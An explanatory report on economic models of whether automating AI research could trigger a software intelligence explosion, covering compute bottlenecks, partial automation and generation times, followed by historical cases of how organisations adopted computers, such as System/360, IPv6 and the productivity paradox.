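L = H + A × K_inf / c

where H is the human staff, K_inf is inference compute and c is the compute that one AI researcher needed when such systems first arrived. Doubling algorithmic efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, who then work on the next improvement. The staff and the chips stay constant. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* has the same basic structure, with constant compute for experiments and labour that grows in proportion to the level of software.

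Let s be the percentage by which research effort rises when labour rises by 1%. When almost all labour comes from AI, a 1% rise in A raises L by about 1%, so progress accelerates as long as φ + λs exceeds 1. As labour grows and compute stays fixed, the change in s depends on σ, which leads to Whitfill and Wu's three conditions.

| σ | s in the long run | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
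| below 1 | falls to 0 | φ > 1 |
| exactly 1 | stays at 1 − α | φ + (1 − α)λ > 1 |
| above 1 | rises to 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

For example, if φ = 0.4, λ = 0.8 and α = 0.5, the left-hand sides are 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, so an explosion happens only if σ is above 1.

A σ below 1 nearly rules out an intelligence explosion in this model because research effort cannot rise above a ceiling. Near that ceiling, extra AI researchers add almost nothing, so progress can accelerate only if each discovery makes the next one enough easier that φ exceeds 1. But in that case, a constant team of people could produce an explosion without any AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, and the evidence reported by Cunningham and colleagues supports them. Estimates for industries from farming to semiconductors fall well below the threshold, and studies of software and AI algorithms don't find values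 above it either.

The model still allows a large burst of progress. Suppose φ is two-thirds and λ is 1, so that the returns to research, r = λ/(1 − φ), are 3, and suppose automation multiplies research labour by 1,000 all at once. With equal weights and ρ = −0.4, progress jumps to about five times today's pace, then slows, returning to today's pace once algorithms are about 170 times as efficient. With ρ = −0.2, it starts at ten times today's pace and returns to today's pace after efficiency has grown about 20,000-fold. With ρ = 0, progress never stops accelerating.

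Epoch AI's claim that an explosion would fizzle before a tenfold gain makes sense in this model too, if labour grows gradually from today's level instead of jumping. With the same φ and λ and a ρ of −0.4, acceleration ends when algorithms are 5.7 times as efficient as at the start, and progress until then is never more than about 15% faster than today.

Even a σ above 1 might not be enough for an explosion. Trammell proposes that the tools for dividing, coordinating and recombining researchers' work also limit how many of them can usefully work at once. If those tools improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the conditions above still apply. If they improve more slowly, the explosion comes later, or growth settles at a higher but constant rate. No one has measured how quickly these tools improve.

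### Which experiments count

Another reply from Davidson could overturn the result for σ below 1. He argues that research needs experiments, and that compute matters only because experiments use it. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. In Whitfill and Wu's equation, A would then multiply both K and L. Since the CES function doubles when both inputs double, research effort would rise in proportion to A whatever the value of σ. The condition for an explosion would be φ + λ > 1, as if the inputs were substitutes.

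The sceptic's rejoinder is that only near-frontier experiments count, meaning those close in size to the largest training runs, such as experiments that use 1% of a company's compute. Whitfill and Wu write the number of such experiments as

E = x × K_res / K_tra

where K_res is research compute, K_tra is the compute for training a frontier model and x is the benefit of learning from smaller tests. If the two amounts of compute are equal, a company can run one full-scale experiment. If it can learn as much from tests a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000 and it can run 1,000. Better algorithms don't raise E, because they improve the experiments and the frontier model in the same proportion. A company that uses its gains to train a more capable model has to test its ideas on more capable models too. With E fixed and σ below 1, the ceiling returns.

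Davidson gives two answers. The first is that researchers may be able to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments, in which case x would keep rising. The second is that the rejoinder implies algorithmic progress should already have slowed. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade, but algorithmic progress did not slow.

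The second answer is weaker than it looks, because a company whose research budget grew along with its training runs could have kept up its near-frontier experiments while the world total fell. On the first answer, Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already make some extrapolations from very small scales. However, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few innovations that help more at larger scales. One example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Chan and colleagues say brings large gains at high training compute but relatively small ones at low compute. A laboratory limited to small experiments might have overlooked it.

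A company could also avoid the problem raised in the rejoinder for a time by training models of the same capability with less and less compute, and testing its ideas on those. It would then have more and more AI researchers, but they would not become more able.

### The abacus objection

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection to the formula. The CES function treats labour and compute symmetrically when their weights are equal, so if unlimited labour with fixed compute can speed up research only about sixfold, the same limit applies to unlimited compute with fixed labour. He imagined an AI company with today's staff whose only computing power was a man with an abacus. Its economists could use the same formula to argue that modern chips would make their research only a few times faster, which is absurd.

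Davidson replied that the calculation assumes neither input is already a hard bottleneck. At the abacus company, another researcher would be worth almost nothing, so compute would clearly be the constraint. Today's companies pay researchers high salaries and also want more chips, which suggests that both inputs still matter.

The historical record supports Greenblatt's objection more strongly than the thought experiment does. He estimated that compute for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude in the 13 years to 2025, while the number of people working on frontier AI grew by three or four. If ρ is −0.4 and the two inputs have equal weight today, the formula implies that compute was so scarce at the start of that period that doubling the number of researchers would have raised the speed of progress by about 1%. That is hard to believe, because a few researchers with modest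 hardware were making major advances at the time.

Davidson found Greenblatt's argument compelling against the simple version of the model, which uses raw compute, and it moved him further towards a ρ above −0.2. He thought it had less force if the second input is near-frontier experiments. Their number has not risen by orders of magnitude, so the two inputs have stayed closer to balance. A sceptic can therefore still defend the version that uses near-frontier experiments.

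### How likely an explosion is in these models

Davidson estimates a 10–40% chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks. He defines this as effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. Effective training compute is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so with fixed hardware, algorithmic efficiency would have to double about every three weeks. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of recent algorithmic progress, which range from about threefold to tenfold a year. At those rates, the same gain would take five to ten years.

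The definition excludes a good deal that most people would consider dramatic, such as the 20,000-fold gain in the example with ρ = −0.2.

More recent work has not settled which version of the model is right. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues called the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed, and said that the limited data count against a software explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs. Whitfill and Wu's estimates of σ fall on opposite sides of 1, depending on whether they use raw compute or near-frontier experiments. The conditions also assume that AI has replaced human researchers completely and that the stock of chips never grows. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues relax both assumptions in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), and find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough.

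Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could measure σ by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. Because this would be expensive, they also suggest using AI labour in place of human labour, or asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. The managers' answers would need to be very precise, because the formula's predictions for doubled labour differ by only two percentage points between a ceiling of 6 and a ceiling of 32. Using AI labour looks more promising, because a company can multiply it by a hundred or a thousand while keeping compute for experiments fixed, and the predictions for such large increases differ widely.

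## Models of partial automation and of the time each improvement takes

Whitfill and Wu's conditions apply once AI can do everything a human researcher does. Until then, people and machines share the work, and the part machines can't yet do may become the bottleneck. Economists model this by dividing work into many tasks and tracking which still need people.

### Tasks that resist automation

The standard model of partial automation comes from Aghion, Jones and Jones's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They assume that output requires many tasks, and that these are complements, with an elasticity of substitution, σ, below 1. Machines are spread evenly over the share b of tasks they can do, and workers over the remaining 1 − b.

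Now suppose the supply of machines becomes unlimited. Output approaches

L / (1 − b)^(1/(1 − σ))

where L is what the workers could produce if they did every task themselves. If σ is 0.5, output can rise at most fourfold when machines do half the tasks, and a hundredfold when they do 90%. Amdahl's law gives limits of 2 and 10 for the same shares. The limits here are higher because workers whose tasks disappear move to the tasks that are left. In the second case, that puts ten times as many people on each remaining task.

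The work that still needs people also takes up a growing share of spending. This is the Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that industries whose productivity grows quickly tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while those that improve slowly expand. Agriculture is a familiar example, and so are computers, which are everywhere but have fallen in price so fast that they account for only a few per cent of national income. Aghion and colleagues infer that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

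They then apply the model to research. A single jump in the share of research that machines can do gives a one-off boost, and then progress returns to its old long-run rate. If machines instead take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, a fixed number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. With σ at 0.5, taking over 5% of what remains each year raises the limit on research by about 11% a year, which can sustain steady growth even though ideas get harder to find. Growth explodes if machines can do every task, but not if σ is below 1 and people still have to do some fixed share of the tasks, however small.

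### Weak links in the wider economy

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calls tasks that hold back everything else "weak links." *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices very quickly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 and calculate that GDP would rise by only about 18% if AI performed a third of the economy's work, roughly all the cognitive tasks, with infinite productivity. The gain would be 50% if σ were 0.5, and GDP would more than triple if σ were 0.75. These calculations hold the output of all other work fixed, so they assume that the people whose jobs AI took over contribute nothing more. If those people all moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive there as the people and machines already doing them, the gain at a σ of 0.3 would be nearly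 80%, though it would still happen only once.

To find out how much past growth came from automation, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT estimate which tasks machines had taken over in several American industries, and when. From these estimates, they calculate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. They also find that private business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950. The approach is inventive, but the results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, the gap between the two rates of improvement in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

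Their forecasts use a model in which machines gradually take over both production and research. If machines keep improving at the rate they have across private business, economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and incomes become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones sums this up in a set of slides as "Growth could indeed explode — but slowly!" In the slower scenario, growth looks the same for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or leave 3% to people forever. Decades of ordinary growth would therefore be weak evidence of whether an explosion was coming.

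Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disputes these forecasts and expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. It argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour, and predicts general-purpose robots by around 2030. The first point is correct within the model, because machines that can do every task can also multiply to relieve any shortage of workers. The robot forecast is much less certain, because it assumes that AI's rapid gains on cognitive tests will carry over to physical work. Bayesian Investor accepts that other weak links, such as energy, would still limit growth.

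We can't learn much from this about AI research specifically. In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas come from spending ordinary economic output, so research can only be automated at the same pace as everything else. The tasks they expect to need people for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class, aren't part of AI research.

### Two conditions for an explosion in AI research

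Tadepalli uses the same approach for AI research alone, and lets AI's progress determine how quickly it takes over tasks. The model separates two kinds of improvement. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. *Efficiency* is how much research AI produces on those tasks per unit of inference compute, so it includes doing a task better as well as doing it with less compute.

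The table shows why both matter. It gives research output as a multiple of what the human staff could produce alone, with σ at 0.5.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour worth 10 times the human staff | AI labour worth 1,000 times the staff | Unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 90% | 11 | 93 | 100 |
| 99% | 11 | 926 | 10,000 |

If AI can do only half the tasks, making it more efficient soon stops helping, because the tasks people still do limit overall progress (the Baumol effect). If AI labour is equivalent to only ten times the human staff, raising the share of tasks it can do from 90% to 99% adds nothing, because the same chips have to cover more work.

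Tadepalli's equation for progress is

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here, A is the general level of AI technology, R is research output and δ is a constant. As in Whitfill and Wu's model, λ is lower when researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and equals 1 − φ in their notation. Whenever A rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. With human staff and chips fixed, an explosion requires

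λη > β

λμ > (1 − σ)β

The first condition is that efficiency improves fast enough to supply the extra research needed as ideas get harder to find. The second is that the share of research that only people can do shrinks fast enough not to hold back the rest. The second condition is easier to meet when σ is higher, because the remaining human tasks then matter less. Progress can keep accelerating only if both conditions hold. They can hold even if people always do some of the research, so an explosion doesn't require full automation.

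Dividing each left-hand side by its right-hand side gives two "returns", both of which must exceed 1. Efficiency returns are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. Capability returns are the number of times the maximum amount of research possible with unlimited AI labour doubles when cumulative research doubles.

Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold. The 2.5-fold figure is a weighted average of four estimates. Three are between 2.5-fold and 3.2-fold a year, but the fourth is about 9% a year because it excludes improvements that help more at larger scales. The efficiency returns would be about 1.26 without the fourth estimate and about 0.1 with it alone.

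The capability estimate is less direct because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli starts from the *time horizon* measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. This is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Since 2023 it has doubled about every 131 days, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software rather than more training compute. If research has the same mix of short and long tasks as METR's test suite, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. This gives capability returns of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

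That figure is less reliable than it looks, because the 60% comes from only 15 tasks that take people more than four hours. Including all tasks longer than an hour lowers the capability returns to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much research lacks, so people's share of real research may be shrinking more slowly.

In 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges, both conditions held 49% of the time. Only the capability condition held in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Tadepalli cautions that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover some noisy and conflicting evidence. The outcome depends most on the rate of efficiency progress. Knowing that rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all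 five other inputs together. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

An explosion in this model may also be very gradual. The lower of the two returns sets the long-run acceleration. With a return of 1.07, cumulative research, adjusted for duplicated work, would have to grow a thousandfold to make progress about 1.6 times as fast.

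The model's most serious omission is research and training compute, so a shortage of either cannot slow progress in the model. This probably makes an explosion look more likely than it should. Companies have run more experiments as their staff has grown, and some of the efficiency gains that Tadepalli credits to researchers must have come from those experiments. If the number of chips were fixed, that contribution would stop growing. Tadepalli reports that research inputs grow about 3.2-fold a year if they include compute for experiments. At that rate, the efficiency returns would be 0.8 and the first condition would fail.

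Other omissions could make the model underestimate acceleration. It assumes that people always do some share of the tasks, so it can't describe what happens if AI research becomes fully automated. If AI became better than any person at choosing research directions, the model would count this only as greater efficiency at that task, although some forecasters expect such judgement to be a major cause of acceleration.

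### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

If both of Tadepalli's conditions hold, AI technology becomes infinite on some finite date, and its curve on a graph approaches a vertical line, called an asymptote. Few people in this field expect anything to become literally infinite, but many of their models have this shape. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that a vertical asymptote is harder to achieve than those models suggest. He works out what separates growth rates that rise without limit from output that becomes infinite on a finite date, a distinction Aghion and colleagues had already drawn.

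Modellers often assume that dA/dt is proportional to A raised to some power. If the power is 1, growth is exponential, and if it is even slightly higher, A reaches infinity in a finite time. There seems to be nothing in between. But Ord considers

dA/dt = A log A

Let u stand for log A. Then u grows at a rate equal to u, so u grows exponentially, and A is the exponential of an exponential:

A(t) = A₀^(e^t)

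If A starts at 10, it rises to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million over equal intervals, with the number of zeros doubling each time. A eventually overtakes any exponential but is finite on every date.

Any such equation, dA/dt = f(A), can be tested for an asymptote by integrating 1/f(A) from the starting level, A₀, to infinity, which adds up the time A spends on each small step upwards. For f(A) = A², the total is 1/A₀, so there is an asymptote, but for f(A) = A log A the total is infinite, so there is none. Ord suggests that the second equation could apply if A were the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity were proportional to log A. He considers this a narrow possibility, since a little duplicated work or a small rise in the difficulty of finding ideas would be enough to prevent it.

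It becomes important once the model includes the time that improvement takes. An AI system can't help design its successor's successor until someone has built the successor. Progress therefore comes in rounds, and Ord calls the length of a round the *generation time*. The table compares two hypothetical cases that both start at a level of 1. In the first, every round takes three months and adds the square of the current level, so the gains become enormous. In the second, every round adds 1 but takes half as long as the round before.

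| Round | Growing gains, fixed rounds | Fixed gains, shrinking rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 at month 3 | 2 at month 3 |
| 2 | 6 at month 6 | 3 at month 4.5 |
| 3 | 42 at month 9 | 4 at month 5.25 |
| 4 | 1,806 at month 12 | 5 at month 5.63 |
| 5 | 3.3 million at month 15 | 6 at month 5.81 |
| 6 | 11 trillion at month 18 | 7 at month 5.91 |

The first case never reaches infinity, even if the gains are far larger, because only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. The second case passes every level before month 6 because an infinite number of rounds fit into six months. Under the smooth equation dA/dt = A², which leaves out generation time, the first case would reach infinity by month 3.

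An asymptote therefore requires the gains to add up to infinity while the generation times shrink quickly enough to add up to a finite total. If generations take 1 month, then ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, each is shorter than the last, but the total time still grows without limit.

The lack of an asymptote in the first case might not be reassuring, because an 11 trillion-fold rise in 18 months would be an intelligence explosion by any reasonable definition.

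The result also affects how to read early data. If some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and its growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, it would stay finite on every date, even though such acceleration is a sign of an approaching asymptote in the usual models. Even a real asymptote in one measure might not mean unlimited intelligence. METR's time horizon would become infinite if a model did every task of the kind in the test suite with perfect reliability, but such a model could still be uncreative or slow to learn. This is another reason for caution about Tadepalli's capability returns, which are based on the assumption that a longer horizon means a smaller share of research left to people.

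### What sets the shortest possible round

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. They range from decades, for replacing today's most advanced method of printing chips, to seconds, for an AI system that rewrites its own scaffold (the software that connects a model to tools and manages its work). But the fastest loops change only a small part of the system. A model that kept rewriting its scaffold without changing itself would probably soon run out of useful changes.

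For a new model, a round includes thinking of improvements (say, four weeks), testing them in experiments (three weeks), training the model (five weeks) and checking the result (one week). If a million automated researchers reduced the thinking to an hour, the round would take about nine weeks instead of thirteen, so it would be only about 1.4 times as fast.

Adding researchers would do little to shorten those nine weeks, even with plenty of chips, because many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. Training is also sequential, since each adjustment to a model starts from the previous one. Testing how a model performs on long tasks takes time too, because it has to complete some of them.

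Better algorithms can shorten some of the wait. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can produce an equally capable model in half the time. But any of that gain a company uses to finish sooner is unavailable for making the model more capable. The company could also train an existing model a little further instead of training a new one, which is quicker but probably achieves less per round. Companies therefore have some control over the minimum time each generation takes, and those in a hurry might accept smaller gains to get more rounds.

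If generation time reaches a floor and each later round improves AI by the same proportion, growth becomes exponential. Ord sketches how an explosion might unfold. Progress would start at the pace of human research and accelerate as automation shortened the rounds. It would then settle into a much faster exponential at machine speed, and finally level off as the room for improvement ran out.

The fast phase depends heavily on the height of the floor. If every round doubled AI's abilities on some measure, a three-month floor would allow a 16-fold gain each year, and a one-month floor would allow about a 4,000-fold gain. Ord doesn't estimate where the floor lies. He suggests that it may be worth requiring leading AI companies to report their current generation times, both for a model's initial training and for the reinforcement learning that follows, in which the model practises tasks that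 a computer can check.

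## Historical cases: how organisations took up computers

Growth modellers mostly have to assume a figure for how quickly a bottleneck eases, but the history of computing provides dated examples of real delays. Computers improved very quickly from the 1960s onwards, but the organisations that bought them had to wait at various times for programmers, for compatible machines, or for their own staff to work out new ways of doing things. These waits ranged from a few years to decades.

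### The programmer shortage

On 7 April 1964, IBM announced System/360, a family of computers that could all run the same programs, according to History of Information's *IBM Introduces the System/360 Family of Computers*. Programs could now be used across models for years to come, so many more became worth writing. Better hardware had moved the bottleneck to people, because there were too few experienced developers to write these programs, a shortage described in the blog post *Iterative Test Driven Development circa 1968* (2020).

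IBM ran into the problem with OS/360, its operating system for the new machines. Fred Brooks, who managed the project, described it in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). More than a thousand people worked on OS/360 at the peak, and it took about 5,000 person-years between 1963 and 1966. The system came out about a year late, cost several times the estimate, and didn't perform well until several releases later.

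Brooks drew the lesson now known as Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Newcomers have to learn the system from the people who are busy building it, and someone has to divide the work again. There is also more communication, because a team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk. Ten people form 45 pairs and twenty form 190.

Suppose everyone on a team works 40 hours a week, and every pair of members has to spend one of those hours talking to each other. In a team of ten, each person spends nine hours talking and has 31 left for other work, which gives the team 310 working hours a week. A team of twenty has 420, only 35% more. A team of thirty has 330, and a team of more than 31 gets less done than the team of ten.

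Now suppose the team of ten has eight weeks of work left, or 2,480 hours, and its manager adds ten people. For four weeks the newcomers produce nothing, and the original staff spend half their remaining time training them. The team completes 420 hours of work in that period and needs another 4.9 weeks for the rest, so it finishes almost a week later than it would have alone. With sixteen weeks of work left, the team would have finished about a week sooner with the ten recruits than without them. The law therefore applies to people added late in a project. It also assumes that most people need to talk to most others. Managers can partly avoid this need by splitting a system into parts that separate teams can build alone.

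In October 1968, NATO's Science Committee sponsored a conference on these problems in Garmisch, Germany. Naur and Randell (1969) edited its report, *Software Engineering*. The historian Thomas Haigh disputes most of the usual account, in which people from every branch of computing met there, found that they all had late, expensive and unreliable projects, and agreed that there was a "software crisis". *Dijkstra's Crisis* (Haigh, 2010) showed that 28 of the 53 full participants had contributed to Algol, a programming language popular with researchers, and that nobody responsible for ordinary business programming attended. Haigh argues that "software crisis" became a common phrase only after 1972, when the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra used it in a prize lecture calling for a small elite of mathematically trained programmers. Hellige (2006), in *Software Engineering Approaches*, considers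 the crisis "greatly exaggerated" by organisers who had a solution to offer.

The OS/360 overruns and the demand for programmers were real all the same, and the shortage has no clear end date. Packaged software helped ease it by letting thousands of customers share the work of one team, and most organisations got around the bottleneck by needing fewer programmers of their own. *Fifty Years of Software Engineering* says that the packaged software industry didn't yet exist in 1968 and later did very well, while some large made-to-order projects still suffer from the problems discussed at Garmisch.

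### Incompatible machines and the change to IPv6

Before System/360, a company that outgrew its computer usually had to rewrite its programs for the next one. Between 1959 and 1964, IBM sold four main product lines, for small and large businesses and for small and large scientific users. No line could run another's programs, and IBM had to maintain four sets of operating systems and programming tools, according to Computer History Wiki's *IBM System/360*. Invention & Technology's *The Ancient History of System/360* calls the cost of rewriting vital programs enormous.

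A single compatible family solved this for future programs but not for those customers already had. IBM therefore added *emulation*, which lets one computer run another's programs at a reasonable speed. Its engineers wrote low-level control instructions into some of the new machines so that these machines could carry out the old ones' commands directly. McCormack, Schansman and Womack, who described emulation of the popular 1401, wrote that IBM had designed System/360 with the conversion problem in mind. Between them, the new models could emulate more than a dozen older ones. *Simulating the IBM 360/50 mainframe from its microcode* (2022) points out that IBM's mainframes still supported the System/360 architecture almost 60 years later.

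This bottleneck lasted less than a decade after business computers became common, and one company ended it by changing its whole product range. The Internet has no company that could do the same. Its standard for addressing and delivering data, IPv4, allows about 4.3 billion addresses, and engineers saw by 1990 that this would be too few. They published the first specification of a successor, IPv6, in December 1995, according to APNIC Labs (2025), the research arm of the Asia-Pacific Internet address registry. IPv6 has a practically unlimited supply of addresses, but a device that uses only IPv6 can't communicate directly with one that uses only IPv4.

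The operators of the ARPANET, the Internet's forerunner, had made a similar change in a day on 1 January 1983, when they shut down every machine and restarted it with the new protocol (Huston 2026, *IPv6*). Nobody can order today's network operators to do the same. Each has to run IPv4 and IPv6 side by side until almost everyone else has IPv6 too, and gains little by adopting it early.

APNIC's *The IPv6 transition* (2024) describes how software developers saw no point in supporting IPv6 until operating systems did, operating system makers saw no point until Internet providers offered it, and providers had no reason to offer it until something used it. When the makers of operating systems finally added support, their users were still on IPv4 networks. One method of carrying IPv6 data across those networks failed in 20–30% of attempts and another in about 40%. Adoption grew quickly only after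 the central pool of IPv4 addresses ran out in 2011 and mobile operators began building 4G networks, which could run both IPv4 and IPv6 at no extra cost. It rose from 0.5% in 2012 to 17.4% at the start of 2018.

IPv6 took thirty years to reach half of Google's users. *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026) reports that the share first passed 50% on 28 March 2026, at 50.10%. It was 73% in France and 72% in India, but 10% in Spain and 4% in Egypt. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) gives a lower worldwide figure of 42%, probably because APNIC weights each country by its estimated number of Internet users. Brazil reached 60% later, on 28 October, according to Telecompaper's *Brazil achieves milestone as 60% of internet users adopt IPv6*.

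The Internet kept growing throughout. Instead of waiting for IPv6, network operators used network address translation, which lets many devices share one IPv4 address. A provider can install it without anyone else's cooperation. By 2024 about 20 billion devices were sharing some 3 billion addresses, or roughly seven devices to each. An address cost $30–40, and APNIC read the stable price as a sign that there was no longer a premium for scarcity. Engineers had found a substitute for the scarce input that was good enough to remove most of the pressure to adopt the better technology, so the slow adoption of IPv6 does not mean that a shortage of addresses held back the Internet for decades.

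### From mainframes to client/server systems

An organisation needs more than compatible equipment. In the late 1980s, large companies ran their accounts, reservations and cash machines on mainframes, powerful central computers that staff found hard to use. The proposed replacement was *client/server* computing, in which easy-to-use personal computers (the clients) share the work over a network with machines that hold the data (the servers). Trade magazines and technologists expected a fairly quick switch.

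Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996), in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, followed 12,545 American computing centres that had a mainframe in 1989. Their data came from a market-research firm's annual surveys and covered close to 60% of the country's large users. Client/server systems had no agreed definition, so they tracked the hardware. The table shows the share of centres that had reached each stage by the end of each year, counting all minicomputers and workstations as servers.

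| Year | Added any server capacity | Added substantial server capacity | Removed the last mainframe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 20% | 6% | 0% |
| 1990 | 33% | 14% | 2% |
| 1991 | 41% | 20% | 4% |
| 1992 | 48% | 27% | 7% |
| 1993 | 54% | 35% | 11% |
| 1994 | 60% | 43% | 15% |

These figures are slightly too low because about a fifth of the centres closed, moved or stopped answering the survey. On a stricter definition of a server, only 42% had started by 1994, when total mainframe capacity was still growing.

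To find out why some centres were slower, Bresnahan and Greenstein used duration models, which estimate how each characteristic of a centre affects how long it waits before an event such as switching. The characteristics were mostly the kinds of software each centre had in 1989. Scientific and engineering users switched first, and the centres with the most complicated systems switched last. If the benefits of switching had decided the order, banks and insurers should have gone first, since they had the most complicated systems and the most complaints about them.

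They favour *co-invention* as the explanation, meaning the changes to software, jobs and procedures that users have to work out for themselves before they can benefit from a technology. An engineer who simulates airflow can move the calculation to a new machine and carry on as before. But a bank's computer system determines what clerks do, what managers see and how customers get their money, so replacing it means redesigning much of the bank. The firms that sold the new equipment could do only some of this work.

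The data fit two other popular explanations less well. One was that suppliers such as IBM had locked customers into their products, and the other was that companies' computing departments obstructed change to protect their own positions. Centres with close ties to their supplier did start later, as did those that had written a lot of complex software in-house, but neither group was clearly slower to get rid of its last mainframe. Departments determined to obstruct change would presumably have kept their last mainframe for longer.

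The co-invention account is persuasive, but the evidence for it is indirect. Bresnahan and Greenstein inferred the cost of redesigning work from the type of software a centre used, rather than measuring it. A bank might also have waited because early servers were less reliable than mainframes. The differences are also moderate. The most complicated centres waited somewhat over 25% longer to start than scientific ones, which would add about a year to a four-year wait. The sample leaves out organisations that had never owned a mainframe and could start with client/server systems, so it probably understates how quickly the whole economy adopted them.

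Over these years, programming tools improved, more programmers learned the new systems, and standards stabilised. Bresnahan and Greenstein conclude from a statistical model that switching became easier, although their raw counts suggest the opposite. Among centres that replaced mainframe capacity with servers, the share that ran both for an extra year rose from 24% at the start of the period to 50% at the end. This may be because the harder cases came later.

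### The productivity paradox

If individual organisations take years to adapt, the effect may show up across a whole economy. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American computing capacity grew about a hundredfold in the 1970s and 1980s, yet growth in output per hour worked fell from over 3% a year in the 1960s to roughly 1% in the 1980s. This became known as the productivity paradox.

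Paul David, in *Computer and Dynamo* (1989), looked for an answer in the history of electric power. Light bulbs were available by 1879, and London and New York had power stations by 1881. But in 1900 only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery, according to *the dynamo the computer and chatgpt*, an article about David's work.

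A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners had to stack the work on several floors around the engine and run all the belts at the same speed (History News Network). The first factories to electrify often just replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the belts, which saved little. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then put up lighter, single-storey buildings, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one without stopping the rest. American manufacturing productivity jumped after the First World War, about forty years after the first power stations. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes much of that jump to this new kind of factory.

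Learning how to use motors explains only part of those forty years. Electricity was expensive at first, and a factory owner with a sound building and a working steam engine had good reason to wait until the building and engine wore out. New designs would have spread slowly even if everyone had understood them from the start.

Company data provide more direct evidence about computers. Brynjolfsson and Hitt, in *Computing Productivity* (2003), studied 527 large American firms between 1987 and 1994. When they compared changes over a single year, firms that bought more computers gained about what the computers cost. Over five to seven years, the gains were up to five times larger. Brynjolfsson and Hitt think the difference came from slower investments that firms made alongside the computers, such as new procedures and training. Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002) found that computers were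 associated with larger productivity gains in firms that also gave teams of employees more say over their work. Firms chose whether to reorganise, so good management could explain part of both results. But if well-managed firms simply bought more computers, that wouldn't explain why the measured gains grew with the length of the comparison.

Some economists doubted that there was much of a paradox, partly because of how output was measured. *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that companies bought most of their computers for service industries, where output is hard to count. If a cash machine saves a bank's customers an hour of queuing, the hour doesn't appear in the bank's output. Such errors surely hid some gains, but services were hard to measure before computers too, so the errors can explain a slowdown only if they grew.

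Oliner and Sichel (1994) gave a simpler reason, which is that there weren't many computers, contrary to Solow's remark that they were everywhere. They calculated that computing equipment made up only about 2% of the value of American business equipment and buildings in 1993. In standard growth accounting, an input's contribution to growth is its share of income multiplied by its growth rate. If computers earned 1% of national income and their number grew by 20% a year, they would add 0.2 percentage points to annual growth, which is hard to detect amid oil shocks and recessions.

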